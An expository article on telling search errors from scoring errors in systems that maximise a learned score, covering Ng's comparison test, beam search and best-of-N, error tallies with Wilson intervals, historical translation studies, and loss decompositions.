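# Approximate search over an approximate score: telling a failed search from a faulty objective

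## A learned score and an approximate search for its maximum

Many machine-learning systems choose an output by searching for the one with the highest score, where the score is an estimate of how good an output is. Speech recognisers, translation systems, chess engines and programs that predict how two proteins fit together all work this way. In nearly all of them, the search covers only a small part of the possible outputs. A bad output may therefore come from a search that missed the highest-scoring output, a score that ranks outputs wrongly, or both.

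Andrew Ng's *Machine Learning Yearning* (2018), a book of advice for engineering teams, gives the example of a speech recogniser that transcribes "I love machine learning" as "I love robots". The recogniser can estimate the probability that any given English sentence is the correct transcript of the audio clip, and it is supposed to print the sentence with the highest estimate. The search may have missed the correct sentence even though it had a higher score, or the estimates may have been wrong, with "I love robots" scoring at least as high as the correct sentence. The output alone doesn't show which happened. Ng describes learning an approximate scoring function and then maximising it with an approximate algorithm as a very common "design pattern" in AI.

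### The parts of the system

Let x be the input, here an audio clip, and y an output, here an English sentence. The candidate space Y is the set of outputs that the system could return in principle, which for the recogniser means every sequence of words in its vocabulary. The score S(y) is the number that the system tries to maximise. It depends on x too, but x stays fixed while the system works on one clip, so the shorter notation does no harm. In Ng's example S(y) is an estimate of P(y | x), the probability that y is the correct transcript given the clip. The whole system is an attempt to compute

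arg max S(y), over all y in Y,

where "arg max" means the output at which S is largest, as distinct from the largest value of S. The search is whatever procedure makes the attempt. If ŷ is the output that it returns, a search error has occurred when S(ŷ) is lower than the maximum of S over Y.

True quality, U(y), is how good an output y is by the designers' standard. For the recogniser, U is high when the sentence matches what the speaker said. The system has no access to U while it runs, and the designers know it only for clips that a person has transcribed or from human judgement afterwards. A scoring error occurs when one output is better than another by U but its score is no higher. People who work on translation and speech usually call this a model error. The survey *Neural Machine Translation* (2019) also distinguishes between a decoder that does not find the highest-scoring translation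 and a model that assigns a higher probability to a worse translation than to a better one.

Any realistic score ranks some pairs of outputs in the wrong order. Most of these errors are harmless because the search would never return either output. The harmful ones involve outputs near the top of the ranking, which the search is designed to find.

Some systems do not search for a maximum. *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues, 2024), a survey of how language models produce text, separates algorithms that approximate an arg max from algorithms that sample, which means drawing an output at random according to some probability distribution. A chatbot that draws one reply and returns it is not maximising anything, so it cannot make a search error. A chatbot that draws several replies and keeps the one with the highest score can make such an error.

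### Why the score is approximate

A recogniser learns its probabilities from a finite set of recordings, and its estimates can be very wrong for speech unlike anything in that set. Ng gives the example of a recogniser trained mostly on clips from quiet places but used mostly to transcribe clips recorded inside cars.

More data would shrink that kind of error, but it would not help where the score measures the wrong thing. Even an exactly correct probability can be a poor guide to quality. Welleck and colleagues repeat the example of a coin that lands heads with probability 0.51 and is tossed 100 times. The single most probable sequence is 100 heads, which is not a typical run of tosses. Similarly, a language model's most probable text can be unrepresentative of its language.

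In other applications there is no definite quantity to estimate. Ng's example is a helicopter that has to learn to land with its engine off. The designers write a reward function that scores whole flight paths. It might give −1,000 for a crash and a positive number for a safe landing, depending on how smooth it was. The function has to weigh the bumpiness of the landing against its distance from the intended spot and the comfort of the passengers. No dataset contains the right trade-off between bumpiness and distance, so somebody has to choose it, and Ng remarks that good reward functions are not easy to design.

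Welleck and colleagues describe a chain of approximations in which a reward function approximates the user's idea of an acceptable output, and the score the algorithm uses approximates the reward. In code generation, the user wants a program that works, a set of hidden tests approximates that goal, and the system uses a different set of tests, available at the time, to choose which program to return. *Information-Gain Rewards over Diversity-Pruned Tests* (2026) documents a faulty program that the available tests missed. The task called for two arrays, A and B, and a series of operations that included copying one array into the other. Instead of copying, the program made A and B two names for the same list, so a later change to one silently changed the other. Only a test that copies, then updates one array, then reads the other can expose this bug, and none of the 16 tests in use did so. The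 program received a perfect score by passing all 16, but failed 4 of the 8 ground-truth tests.

### Why the search is approximate

Ng points out that a vocabulary of 50,000 words allows 50,000ᴺ sentences of N words. For the four words of "I love machine learning", that is about 6 × 10¹⁸ sentences, and a computer that scored a billion a second would need nearly two hundred years to score them all. Current systems mostly build text from word pieces, which are short words and fragments of longer ones. A vocabulary of 32,000 word pieces allows 32,000²⁰ sequences of length 20, about 1.3 × 10⁹⁰.

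A huge candidate space does not by itself rule out an exact answer. The number of routes across a country is also enormous, yet route planners find the shortest one quickly, because the length of a route is the sum of the lengths of its roads and the best way onward from a town does not depend on how the driver got there. Neural text models lack this convenience. They compute the probability of a sentence as a product,

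P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | y₁, x) × P(y₃ | y₁, y₂, x) × …,

in which every factor depends on all the words before it. Two unfinished sentences that end in the same word still have different futures, and the search cannot merge them. *Neural Machine Translation* treats this as a trade. Older translation systems made simplifying assumptions about which words affect which, and could explore very large spaces. Neural models dropped those assumptions, scored translations better, and in exchange had to make do with much simpler searches. Researchers have managed exact search for some translation models, but working systems generally settle for less.

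### Greedy search, beam search and best-of-N

Greedy search builds the output one word at a time, always taking the most probable next word. It is fast, but it never revises an earlier choice. According to *Beyond Tokens*, a survey of decoding methods by Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), greedy search's main weakness is that it can miss very probable words that come after an improbable one.

Beam search keeps k unfinished sentences at a time, where k is called the beam width. At each step it extends each of them with every possible next word and keeps the k most probable results. With k = 1, it is the same as greedy search. *If beam search is the answer, what was the question?* (2020) defines it as a pruned breadth-first search and traces it from older statistical translation systems to neural ones, where it remained the standard method. Beam search tends to find more probable sentences than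 greedy search does, but it isn't guaranteed to find the most probable one.

An invented example shows how it can fail. Suppose the recogniser has already chosen "I love" and has two steps left, counting the end of the sentence as a step. Only three words can come next.

| Next word | Probability | Kept with k = 2? | Best second step | Its probability | Score of the whole |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
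| robots | 0.40 | yes | end of sentence | 0.50 | 0.200 |
| my | 0.35 | yes | robots | 0.40 | 0.140 |
| machine | 0.25 | no | learning | 0.90 | 0.225 |

"I love machine learning" has the highest score, 0.225. But a beam of width 2 keeps "robots" and "my" at the first of the two steps and drops "machine", so it never reaches "learning", which is almost certain after "machine". It returns "I love robots", which scores 0.200. This is a search error, and a beam of width 3 fixes it. *Reproducing and Dissecting Denoising Language Models for Speech Recognition* (2025) describes the same mechanism in real recognisers, where pruning discards a correct label at an early step even though it would have led to a better sequence overall.

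Suppose the probability of "learning" after "machine" is instead 0.70, so that "I love machine learning" scores 0.175. The beam of width 2 still returns "I love robots", as would a beam of any other width or a search through every sentence. "I love robots" now has the highest score, so the search worked correctly and the fault is in the probabilities.

Best-of-N generates N complete responses to a prompt from a model, then uses a score function to select the one with the highest score (Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment*). The score often comes from a separate model, such as a reward model trained on human preferences. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the procedure as a Monte Carlo search, meaning one that relies on random draws. Best-of-N needs only finished samples, so it works on models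 available only through a company's interface, which often doesn't provide the word-by-word probabilities that beam search requires.

The outputs that best-of-N can find depend on what the generating model is likely to produce. An output with probability p in a single draw has probability 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ of appearing at least once in N independent draws. In the example above, where "I love machine learning" has probability 0.225, eight draws include it about 87% of the time. An output with a probability of one in a thousand has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a hundred draws, however high its score. Some users therefore draw many samples. In *MassiveFold Data for CASP16‐CAPRI*, Raouraoua, Lensink and Brysbaert (2025) used versions of the AlphaFold2 network to generate 8,040 structures per target for most targets in CASP16, a blind contest in protein structure prediction. For each of these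 targets, they submitted the five structures to which AlphaFold gave the highest confidence.

### The pattern in six fields

The pattern recurs in fields that have little else in common.

| Field | Score S(y) | Search | True quality U(y) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition | Estimated probability of the sentence given the audio | Beam search | Match with the words spoken |
| Translation | Estimated probability of the translation given the source | Beam search | Faithfulness and fluency, as judged by people or against reference translations |
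| Code generation with tests | Result on visible tests, with the model's own probability to break ties | Generate many programs, select one | Correct behaviour, judged by held-out tests |
| Game playing | Evaluation of a position | Look ahead through moves and replies to a limited depth | Outcome of the game under best play |
| Protein docking | Energy or other rating of a pose (low energy counts as a high score) | Try many rotations and shifts, then rank | Closeness to the structure found by experiment |
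| Reinforcement learning | Reward for a course of action | Training of the controller | How well the behaviour serves the designers' purpose |

The code row follows the set-up in *Fewer Bits, More Tries* (Galanti, Susskind and Malach, 2026). The selector runs the visible tests and returns the passing program with the highest average log-probability per token under the model. If no program passes, it chooses from all of them by the same measure. Separate tests, which the selector never uses, then determine whether the chosen program is correct.

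Games fit the table less neatly because the search also improves the score. A chess game averages 40 moves per player, with roughly 30 legal moves at each position, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026). That makes about 30⁸⁰, or 10¹¹⁸, possible games, far too many for a program to follow every line to checkmate or a draw. A program therefore stops at some depth and applies an evaluation function to the position it has reached. The earliest programs, described in *Learning to Play* (2026), used a hand-written rule that mostly counted the pieces on each side. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, Arthur Samuel's work in the 1950s already used the modern combination of a depth-limited search and a learned evaluation. Current engines differ in both their search and their evaluation. As *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) explains, Stockfish pairs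 a neural evaluation with alpha–beta search, which skips lines that cannot change the choice of move. AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero learn their evaluation through self-play and use Monte Carlo tree search, which mostly explores the lines that look promising so far. All of these programs value a move by evaluating positions several moves later, and *Learning to Play* describes the idea that deeper searches give better approximations as a basic assumption of the approach. Searching deeper therefore also improves a chess engine's estimate of a move, whereas widening the beam in a speech recogniser does not change any sentence's score.

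Docking programs predict how one molecule sits against another. According to *Advances and Challenges in Protein-Ligand Docking*, they try thousands of poses and choose the one with the lowest energy score as their prediction. In reinforcement learning, training is the search: it adjusts a controller to seek high reward. Ng notes that it may not find the maximum.

### Different faults, different work

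A team that blames the search for a bad output will widen the beam, draw more samples or look more moves ahead, while a team that blames the score will collect data, retrain the model, rewrite the reward or add tests. Ng observes that some researchers choose at random to work on the search and others to work on the score, and that they may waste the effort if they don't know the cause. His remedy starts by comparing the score of the correct output with the score of the output the system returned.

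Extra search on a faulty score can make the selected answers worse. When Schweisthal and colleagues applied best-of-N to school mathematics problems, the score of the selected answer kept rising with N, while accuracy peaked and then fell.

Maheshwari and Brylinski (2017), in *Across-proteome modeling of dimer structures*, measured how often each fault occurred in protein docking. They used the docking program ZDOCK to generate 2,000 poses for each pair of proteins in a benchmark and counted a success when at least one sufficiently accurate pose ranked in the top ten. For pairs with experimentally solved structures, judged by a lenient standard of accuracy, the 2,000 poses always included an adequate one, but in 26.6% of cases none reached the top ten. More searching could not have fixed these failures, but re-ranking the same poses with the researchers' own scoring function reduced the failure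 rate to 11.9%. Under a much stricter standard, ZDOCK had generated no sufficiently accurate pose for 19.1% of the pairs, so re-ranking could not have helped with those.

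## Comparing the scores of a good output and the system's output

Ng's Optimization Verification test compares the score of a correct output with the score of the system's output. Suppose a speech recogniser outputs "I love robots" when the correct sentence is "I love machine learning". If the correct sentence has the higher probability, the search is at fault; if its probability is lower or equal, the score is at fault. The test doesn't require knowing the highest score that any sentence could reach.

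### The procedure

Let ŷ be the system's output and y* the reference output, meaning an output known to be better than ŷ. The comparison test has five steps.

1. Run the system on a development set, which is a collection of examples that the team keeps out of training and uses for making decisions, and collect the cases where the output is wrong.
2. Obtain a reference output y* for each of these errors. In speech recognition this is usually a person's transcript of the clip.
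3. Compute S(y*) and S(ŷ) with the same scoring function.
4. If S(y*) > S(ŷ), record a search error. If S(y*) ≤ S(ŷ), record a scoring error.
5. Count how many errors of each kind there are.

Step 3 involves no searching, because the team can score a sentence that the search never reached. In the earlier example with a beam of width 2, the correct sentence scores 0.225 and "I love robots" scores 0.200, so this is a search error. Ng suggests trying a wider beam in such cases. In the variant where the correct sentence scores 0.175, the error is in the scoring.

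The comparison has to use exactly the scoring function that the search was meant to maximise. This is easy to get wrong because many systems do not rank outputs by raw probability. The probability of a longer sentence is a product of more factors, which tends to make it smaller, so some systems divide the log-probability by the number of words. Suppose a three-word output has a log-probability of −6 and the correct five-word sentence has −8. By raw log-probability, the output scores higher, so this would be a scoring error. Per word, the output scores −2.0 and the correct sentence −1.6, so it would be a search error.

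Other systems combine several scores. One decoding method in *Reproducing and Dissecting Denoising Language Models for Speech Recognition* starts with the recogniser's log-probability for a sentence, adds a weighted log-probability from a second model, and subtracts a weighted term for how probable the sentence is regardless of the audio. Anyone testing such a system has to compute all three terms for the reference, with the same weights.

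### Ties and imperfect references

The test treats a tie as a fault in the score, because y* is better than ŷ and a score that ranked them correctly would be strictly higher for y*. If several outputs share the highest score, a search that returns any one of them has found the maximum, and nothing in the score would make a more thorough search return a different one.

Two sentences rarely have exactly the same probability, but ties are common when the score is the number of tests passed. The faulty array-copying program described earlier passed all 16 tests. A correct program would also pass all 16, so the two would tie and the verdict would be a scoring error. That verdict is right because generating more programs would only yield more that pass all 16, while one new test could distinguish the correct program from the faulty one. If the system breaks ties with a second criterion, such as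 the model's probability for each program, that criterion is part of the score and belongs in the comparison.

The reference y* has to be better than the system's output ŷ, but it does not have to be the best possible output. If S(y*) > S(ŷ), then ŷ is not the highest-scoring output, whether or not something better than y* exists. If S(y*) ≤ S(ŷ), the worse output scores at least as high as the better one, which is a scoring error. Ng applies the same reasoning to a helicopter controller, using the flight of a human pilot who is good but perhaps not optimal as the reference. The test is usable in translation for the same reason, since a sentence can have many good translations and nobody can say which is the best.

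The test requires a reference that is better than the system's output. If the person who transcribed the clip misheard it and the recogniser got it right, the reference should score lower, but the test would record a scoring error. In translation, the system's sentence may differ from the reference and be just as good. It is therefore worth reading each pair before scoring it and dropping those in which the system's output is acceptable.

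### From single verdicts to a tally

The result for one clip is a poor guide to what a team should do next, so Ng recommends testing every error in the development set. In his example, 95% of the errors are due to the scoring function and 5% to the search. With 100 errors, the correct transcript would score no higher than the output on 95 clips and higher on 5.

Ng concludes that any improvement to the search would realistically eliminate only about 5% of the errors, so the team should work on the score. If the recogniser gets 10% of all clips wrong, a perfect search would bring that down to about 9.5%. This slightly overstates the gain, since a better search may replace one wrong sentence with another.

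The figure of 5% is also an estimate from a sample. Another 100 errors from the same recogniser might contain 2 search errors, or 9. A 95% Wilson interval, a standard way of expressing this uncertainty for a proportion, runs from

(p + z²/2n − z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

to the same expression with a plus sign before the square root. Here p is the observed proportion, n is the number of errors, and z is 1.96. For p = 0.05 and n = 100 the interval is about 2% to 11%. The simpler textbook formula, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), works badly when one of the counts is small. With no search errors in 100 it gives an interval of zero width, as if the team had proved that search errors never happen, whereas the Wilson interval runs from 0% to about 4%.

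| Search errors found | Errors examined | 95% Wilson interval for the share due to search |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 1% to 24% |
| 5 | 100 | 2% to 11% |
| 50 | 1,000 | 4% to 7% |
| 45 | 100 | 36% to 55% |

A sample of 100 errors is enough when one kind of error far outnumbers the other. Even if the true share of search errors were 11%, nearly nine errors in ten would still come from the score. But a team that finds 45 search errors in 100 can't tell which kind is more common, and would need to examine more errors before relying on the count.

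These intervals assume that the errors are independent and representative of those the team wants to fix. A hundred errors from one noisy recording session are likely to share a cause, so they carry less information than a hundred errors from different speakers.

### A tally from a working recogniser

*Reproducing and Dissecting Denoising Language Models for Speech Recognition* (December 2025) reports a tally of this kind and what happened when the search improved. In the systems studied, a recogniser transcribes the audio, and a denoising language model then generates a corrected version from the whole transcript, mistakes included. To train the denoising model, the researchers converted a large body of text into synthetic speech and ran the recogniser on it to get pairs of faulty transcripts and correct sentences.

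In the simplest set-up, the score is the probability that the denoising model assigns to a corrected sentence, given the recogniser's transcript. The researchers recorded a search error when the model gave the correct sentence a higher probability than the one the system returned, and a model error when the correct sentence was not the model's most probable one. The following results are for test-other, the harder of the two test sets in LibriSpeech, a widely used collection of read-aloud speech.

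| Method | Counted search errors (% of sentences) | Model errors (% of sentences) | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy search | 0.88 | 39.61 | 4.70% |
| Beam search, width 64 | 0.07 | 40.12 | 4.46% |
| Combined score, choosing among 32 candidates from each model | 0.68 | 35.79 | 3.74% |

The word error rate is wrong, missing and added words as a percentage of the words in the correct transcripts. A fourth method, in which the denoising model only ranked candidates from the recogniser, had 0.88% search errors and 36.54% model errors. For every method, counted search errors were below 1% of sentences and model errors were between about 36% and 40%.

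For greedy search, search errors and model errors add up to 40.49%. If every wrong sentence is counted as one or the other, search errors made up about 2.2% of the wrong sentences, and on Ng's reading a perfect search could remove about that many. Using a beam of width 64 comes close to testing this prediction, because it removed nearly all the counted search errors. But while search errors fell by 0.81 percentage points, model errors rose by 0.51 points, so the total fell only to 40.19% and less than 1% of the wrong sentences disappeared. Most likely, the wider beam often found a different wrong sentence that the model rated higher than the correct one.

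The word error rate fell from 4.70% to 4.46%, a relative drop of about 5%, which is more than you would expect from the tally. On the easier test set, test-clean, counted search errors fell from 0.69% of sentences to none, and the word error rate fell from 2.47% to 2.21%, about a tenth. The two measures can differ because the tally counts every wrong sentence once, however many of its words are wrong. A better search can turn a transcript with six wrong words into one with two, which lowers the word error rate without making the sentence correct. A team that cares about words rather than whole sentences could weight each error in its tally by the number of wrong words.

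Changing the score helped more than widening the beam, as expected from the tally. Ranking the same 64 candidates from the denoising model's beam by the combined score, instead of by the denoising model's own probability, lowered the word error rate on test-other from 4.46% to 3.95%, about twice the gain from widening the beam from 1 to 64. Filling half of the list with the recogniser's own candidates lowered the error rate further, to 3.74%.

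The researchers add in a footnote that their method misses some search errors, because it detects one only when the correct sentence scores higher than the output. Suppose the correct sentence has a probability of 0.10, the output has 0.20, and a third sentence that the search never reached has 0.30. The search has failed to find the maximum, but because the output scores higher than the correct sentence, the method records only a model error. To count every search error, the researchers would have to know the highest probability that any sentence could have for that input, and they explain in the footnote that they never do. The figure of 0.88% is therefore a minimum.

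The researchers conclude from the low counts that their searches are quite effective at finding the most probable sentence and that the main limitation is the model. The experiments with the combined score support the claim about the model. The claim about the search has weaker support, because in roughly 40% of the sentences the comparison could not have revealed a search error. Some further evidence for it is that doubling the beam width again, from 64 to 128, barely changed the word error rate, which was 4.44% at 128.

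### Earlier uses in translation and speech recognition

The distinction between the two kinds of error is much older than Ng's book. Its early history in translation is tied to speech recognition, because the first statistical translation systems borrowed their search methods from speech recognisers. One of these methods was the stack decoder, used for speech since 1969, which keeps a list of unfinished sentences and repeatedly extends the most promising one. The search is harder in translation because a transcript follows the order of the sounds, whereas a translation can rearrange the words, and n words can come in n! different orders.

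To translate a French sentence f, these systems looked for the English sentence e that maximised P(f | e) × P(e). A translation model gave the probability of the French sentence given the English one, and a language model gave the probability of the English sentence. The term "model error" suits these systems because a bad score had to come from one of the two models. By 1990, researchers were describing the comparison that Ng later recommended. When the program's translation was unacceptable, they compared its score with that of the translator's sentence, and if the translator's sentence scored higher, they called the failure a search error.

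Wang and Waibel (1997) pointed out in *Decoding Algorithm in Statistical Machine Translation* that the only way to show that the search missed the highest-scoring translation is to produce one that scores higher than the system's output. A human translation is an easy candidate to try, but it doesn't always score higher even when the search has failed.

Germann, Jahr and colleagues avoided this problem for short sentences in *Fast Decoding and Optimal Decoding for Machine Translation* (2001) by building a slow decoder that always found the highest-scoring translation in the space they allowed. They could then check the output of faster decoders against the true maximum instead of a reference. A human evaluator also judged whether each translation was perfect, meaning it conveyed the full meaning in flawless English. Together, the two checks gave six possible outcomes. The last column shows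 how often each occurred when a fast greedy decoder translated 101 French sentences of six words.

| Outcome | Output has the highest score? | Highest-scoring translation is perfect? | Output is perfect? | Sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No error | Yes | Yes | Yes | 38 |
| Pure model error | Yes | No | No | 45 |
| Deadly search error | No | Yes | No | 5 |
| Fortuitous search error | No | No | Yes | 2 |
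| Harmless search error | No | Yes | Yes | 1 |
| Compound error | No | No | No | 10 |

The greedy decoder missed the highest-scoring translation for 18 of the 101 sentences. Only 5 of these misses replaced a perfect translation with a bad one, and 2 did the opposite, so switching to the exact decoder reduced the number of bad translations from 60 to 57. For sentences of eight words, the greedy decoder missed the highest-scoring translation 43 times out of 101. It produced 75 bad translations, and the exact decoder produced 76.

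The exact decoder changed quality only slightly but took much longer. It averaged 47.5 seconds for a six-word sentence, against 0.07 seconds for the greedy decoder, and more than eight minutes for an eight-word sentence. Germann and colleagues concluded that significant improvement would come from better models. Comparing the outputs of several decoders also let them quickly find bugs in the greedy decoder and improve its search.

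*Fast and optimal decoding for machine translation* (Germann, Jahr and colleagues, 2004), an extended version of the work, added BLEU scores, which measure how many short runs of words a translation shares with a human reference. A stack decoder that missed the model's highest-scoring translation for 20 of the eight-word sentences had a BLEU score of 0.162, compared with 0.157 for the exact decoder. The researchers regarded these scores as rough estimates because the test set was so small, and a gap of 0.005 is too small to show that the search errors helped.

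## What the comparison proves and what it leaves open

Each result of the comparison test proves a fault in either the search or the score, but leaves open whether the other is faulty too. If the test shows a search error, the score may still be wrong, and if it shows a scoring error, the search may still have missed the maximum.

### Five candidates

Suppose a system can return only five outputs.

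| Output | True quality U | Score S | Examined by the search? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 1.0 | −4.0 | no |
| *b* | 0.8 | −3.5 | no |
| *c* | 0.4 | −5.0 | yes |
| *d* | 0.0 | −3.0 | no |
| *e* | 0.2 | −6.0 | yes |

The search examines only *c* and *e*, and returns *c* because it has the higher score. With *a* as the reference, the test compares −4.0 with −5.0 and correctly finds a search error, since three of the five outputs score higher than *c*. But if the team then builds an exact search, the system will return *d*, which has the highest score but is the worst output, and quality will fall from 0.4 to 0.0.

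The team could not have foreseen the problem by choosing a different reference. Only *a* and *b* are better than *c*, and both score higher than *c*, so either one gives the same verdict. The test compares the reference with the system's current output, so it misses the dangerous output, *d*, which the search has never reached. Once the exact search is in place and the system returns *d*, a second test with *a* as the reference reveals a scoring error, so the test is worth repeating after every repair.

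The score puts five of the ten possible pairs in the wrong order, and four of those pairs include *d*. If *d* had scored −7.0 instead, exact search would return *b*, with a quality of 0.8, and the advice to work on the search would have been good. The original test leads to the same conclusion in both cases.

Germann and colleagues called this a compound error, and they could recognise it only because they had an exact decoder. In neural translation, an output like *d* can be an empty sentence. *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors* (2019) found that the empty sentence had the highest score for 51.8% of the sentences tested.

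A scoring-error verdict can hide a search error, as in the speech recogniser's tally. Suppose the search examines *b* and *c* and returns *b*. The reference *a* scores lower than *b*, so the verdict is a scoring error, but the search has also missed *d*, which scores higher than *b*. Because *d* is a worse output than *b*, improving the search before the score would make the result worse.

The two verdicts also depend on different assumptions. If the reference y* scores higher than the output ŷ, there is a search error as long as the system could have returned y*, even if y* is a terrible output. If y* scores lower, there is a scoring error as long as y* is better than ŷ, even if the system could not have returned y*.

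### Splitting the loss between the score and the search

Let "best" be the output with the highest true quality and "top" the output with the highest score. The loss is the difference in quality between the best output and the one the system returned. It splits into two parts:

U(best) − U(ŷ) = [U(best) − U(top)] + [U(top) − U(ŷ)].

The loss from the score, U(best) − U(top), is the quality that the system would lose even with a perfect search. The loss from the search, U(top) − U(ŷ), is the quality that it loses by returning ŷ instead of the highest-scoring output. In the example, the best output is *a*, the top output is *d* and the system returns *c*. The loss from the score is 1.0 − 0.0 = 1.0 and the loss from the search is 0.0 − 0.4 = −0.4. They add up to 0.6, the difference in quality between *a* and *c*.

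The loss from the score can't be negative, because no output is better than the best one. The loss from the search can be negative, because the top output is guaranteed to score at least as high as ŷ but not to be as good. If it is worse, the score has ranked a worse output level with or above a better one, so a negative loss from the search always implies a scoring error. In the example, the loss from the search is −0.4 because the poor search misses *d* and returns a better output.

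Learning theory has a similar split, in which the "outputs" are trained models. The score is a model's performance on the training examples, the true quality is its performance on new data, and the search is the training algorithm. Bottou and Bousquet, in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, divide a trained model's excess error into three parts:

- Approximation error arises because the best possible predictor may not belong to the family of models under consideration.
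- Estimation error arises from choosing the model that does best on the training examples, which may not be the one in the family that does best on new data.
- Optimisation error arises because the training algorithm stops before it finds the model that does best on the training examples.

Estimation error corresponds to the loss from the score, and optimisation error to the loss from the search. Bottou and Bousquet define optimisation error by performance on new data, so it too can be negative. *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (2025) gives an example in which a classifier has enough parameters to fit its training data perfectly. When gradient descent, which improves the fit in small steps, stopped at a suitable point, the classifier's error on new data was close to the best achievable. The error rose as gradient descent continued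 towards a perfect fit.

### A bound on the loss

The loss is small if the score is accurate for every output and the search comes close to the maximum score. Suppose S(y) is within ε of U(y) for every y in the candidate space, and S(ŷ) is within δ of the highest score. Then the loss is at most 2ε + δ.

1. U(best) ≤ S(best) + ε, because the score is within ε of the quality.
2. S(best) ≤ S(top), because no output scores higher than the top one.
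3. S(top) ≤ S(ŷ) + δ, because the search came within δ of the maximum.
4. S(ŷ) ≤ U(ŷ) + ε, again because the score is within ε of the quality.

Putting these together gives

U(best) ≤ S(best) + ε ≤ S(top) + ε ≤ S(ŷ) + δ + ε ≤ U(ŷ) + 2ε + δ,

and subtracting U(ŷ) from both ends gives the bound.

The error ε counts twice because the score may underrate the best output and overrate the returned one. No smaller bound holds in general. Suppose output *p* has quality 0.25 and score 0.15, while output *q* has quality 0 and score 0.10. Each score differs from the quality by 0.1. A search that returns *q* is within 0.05 of the maximum score but loses 0.25 in quality, which equals 2 × 0.1 + 0.05.

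The same assumptions limit how much a bad search can improve the result by luck. U(top) is at least S(top) − ε, and U(ŷ) is at most S(ŷ) + ε, so the loss from the search can't be lower than −2ε.

The proof uses the score's accuracy at only two outputs, the best one and ŷ. But nobody knows in advance which output the search will return, and a search for high scores tends to find outputs whose scores are too high, so a score with a small average error can still lead to a large loss.

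The bound also requires S and U to be on the same scale, which log-probabilities and quality ratings are not. Rescaling the score by any increasing function leaves the ranking unchanged, so a team can choose whichever rescaling fits the quality best. No rescaling makes the bound useful for the five candidates, because the score of *d* has to stay above that of *a* although *d* is worse by 1.0. The error at one of them must therefore be more than 0.5, which makes the bound more than 1.0, larger than any loss possible in the example. One badly overrated output is enough to make the guarantee useless, even if the score is accurate everywhere else.

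Jiao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Error Analysis of Deep Learning*, give an inequality of the same form for trained models. On average over training samples, the excess error is at most the approximation error, plus twice the largest gap between a model's error on the sample and its error on the whole population, plus the optimisation error. The largest gap corresponds to ε. Jiao and colleagues measure optimisation error on the training sample, so it corresponds to δ and can't be negative, unlike Bottou and Bousquet's quantity of the same name.

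There is therefore little to gain from making δ much smaller than ε. With ε = 0.1, reducing δ from 0.05 to zero lowers the guaranteed maximum loss from 0.25 to 0.20, and further work on the search cannot lower it below that. Bottou and Bousquet similarly argue that, because performance on the training sample is only an approximation, it shouldn't be necessary to optimise it with great accuracy. For models that are linear in k parameters and trained on n examples, they obtain a bound proportional to ρ + √(k/n), where ρ is how far the algorithm stops from the optimum on the sample. They add that this bound is known to be pessimistic in many important cases.

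### Repairing the search, the score or both

Another way to study the two faults is to replace each part with a perfect version and see what the system returns. The table shows the result for the five candidates.

| | Learned score | True score |
|---|---|---|
| Current search | *c*, quality 0.4 | *c*, quality 0.4 |
| Exact search | *d*, quality 0.0 | *a*, quality 1.0 |

With the true score, the current search still reaches only *c* and *e*, and *c* is the better of the two, so repairing the score alone gains nothing. Repairing the search alone loses 0.4, but repairing both gains 0.6. A team that tried each repair separately and kept only those that helped would discard both.

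Each part's share of the 0.6 gain depends on which part the team repairs first. If it repairs the search first, the search gets −0.4 and the score gets 1.0. If it repairs the score first, the search gets 0.6 and the score gets 0. The averages over the two orders are (−0.4 + 0.6)/2 = 0.1 for the search and (1.0 + 0)/2 = 0.5 for the score. These averages are the Shapley values, which are used in game theory to divide a joint gain among its contributors.

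The averages add up to the total gain and do not depend on which part is repaired first. They do not predict the effect of any repair. The search's average is 0.1, but repairing the search changes quality by either −0.4 or 0.6, depending on whether the score has also been repaired. The averages also do not mean that the score causes five-sixths of the system's errors, since they describe a single output that needs both repairs. The four numbers in the table are more useful than the averages for deciding what to do next.

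Some methods of assigning blame perfect a system's components in only one order. *ASR2K* (2022) splits a speech recogniser's error rate between its language model and the models that handle sound and pronunciation. It simulates perfect sound and pronunciation models, then attributes the remaining error rate to the language model and the reduction to the other models. Perfecting the language model first could produce a different split.

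Ng recommends a similar procedure for systems made of several parts in sequence. For a self-driving car, a person gives the program the exact positions of the other cars and runs the rest of the system unchanged. If the system then plans a much better path, the error is attributed to the part that detects cars. Otherwise, the person corrects the next part. Ng notes that swapping the order of two parts may change the results slightly, but he considers them good guidance either way. That is reasonable when the parts affect the result more or less independently, but in the example with five candidates, changing the order changes the search's contribution from a loss to the whole gain.

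The "true score" column is also easy to fill in incorrectly. In best-of-N, the score only chooses among finished outputs, so a person can stand in for the true score by picking the best of the N. In beam search, the score also decides which unfinished outputs to keep, and a better score would have led the search to different sentences. Picking the best sentence from the old beam can therefore underestimate the gain from a better score.

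### Simulated repairs in an image-captioning system

In *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2016) made this kind of substitution in an image-captioning system. A visual detector lists words for things in the image, a language model uses them to write 500 captions without seeing the image, and a reranker chooses one. The reranker plays the role of the score, while the detector and the language model determine which captions it can choose from.

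The researchers paid crowdworkers to correct each part's output. The workers added words to the detector's list and removed others, rejected captions that were ungrammatical or made no sense, and chose the best of the reranker's top ten captions. The researchers fed each correction back into the system, ran the remaining parts, and had other workers rate the final caption. The following results are for 1,000 images.

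| Parts corrected | Satisfactory captions | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | |
| Visual detector | 68.0% | +10.2 |
| Language model | 59.3% | +1.5 |
| Reranker | 73.6% | +15.8 |
| All three | 86.9% | +29.1 |

The three separate gains add up to 27.5 points, close to the 29.1 points from correcting everything. The repairs interfered with one another far less than in the five-candidate example. The experiment also showed that the system's designers were wrong to assume that improving the detector would help more than improving the reranker.

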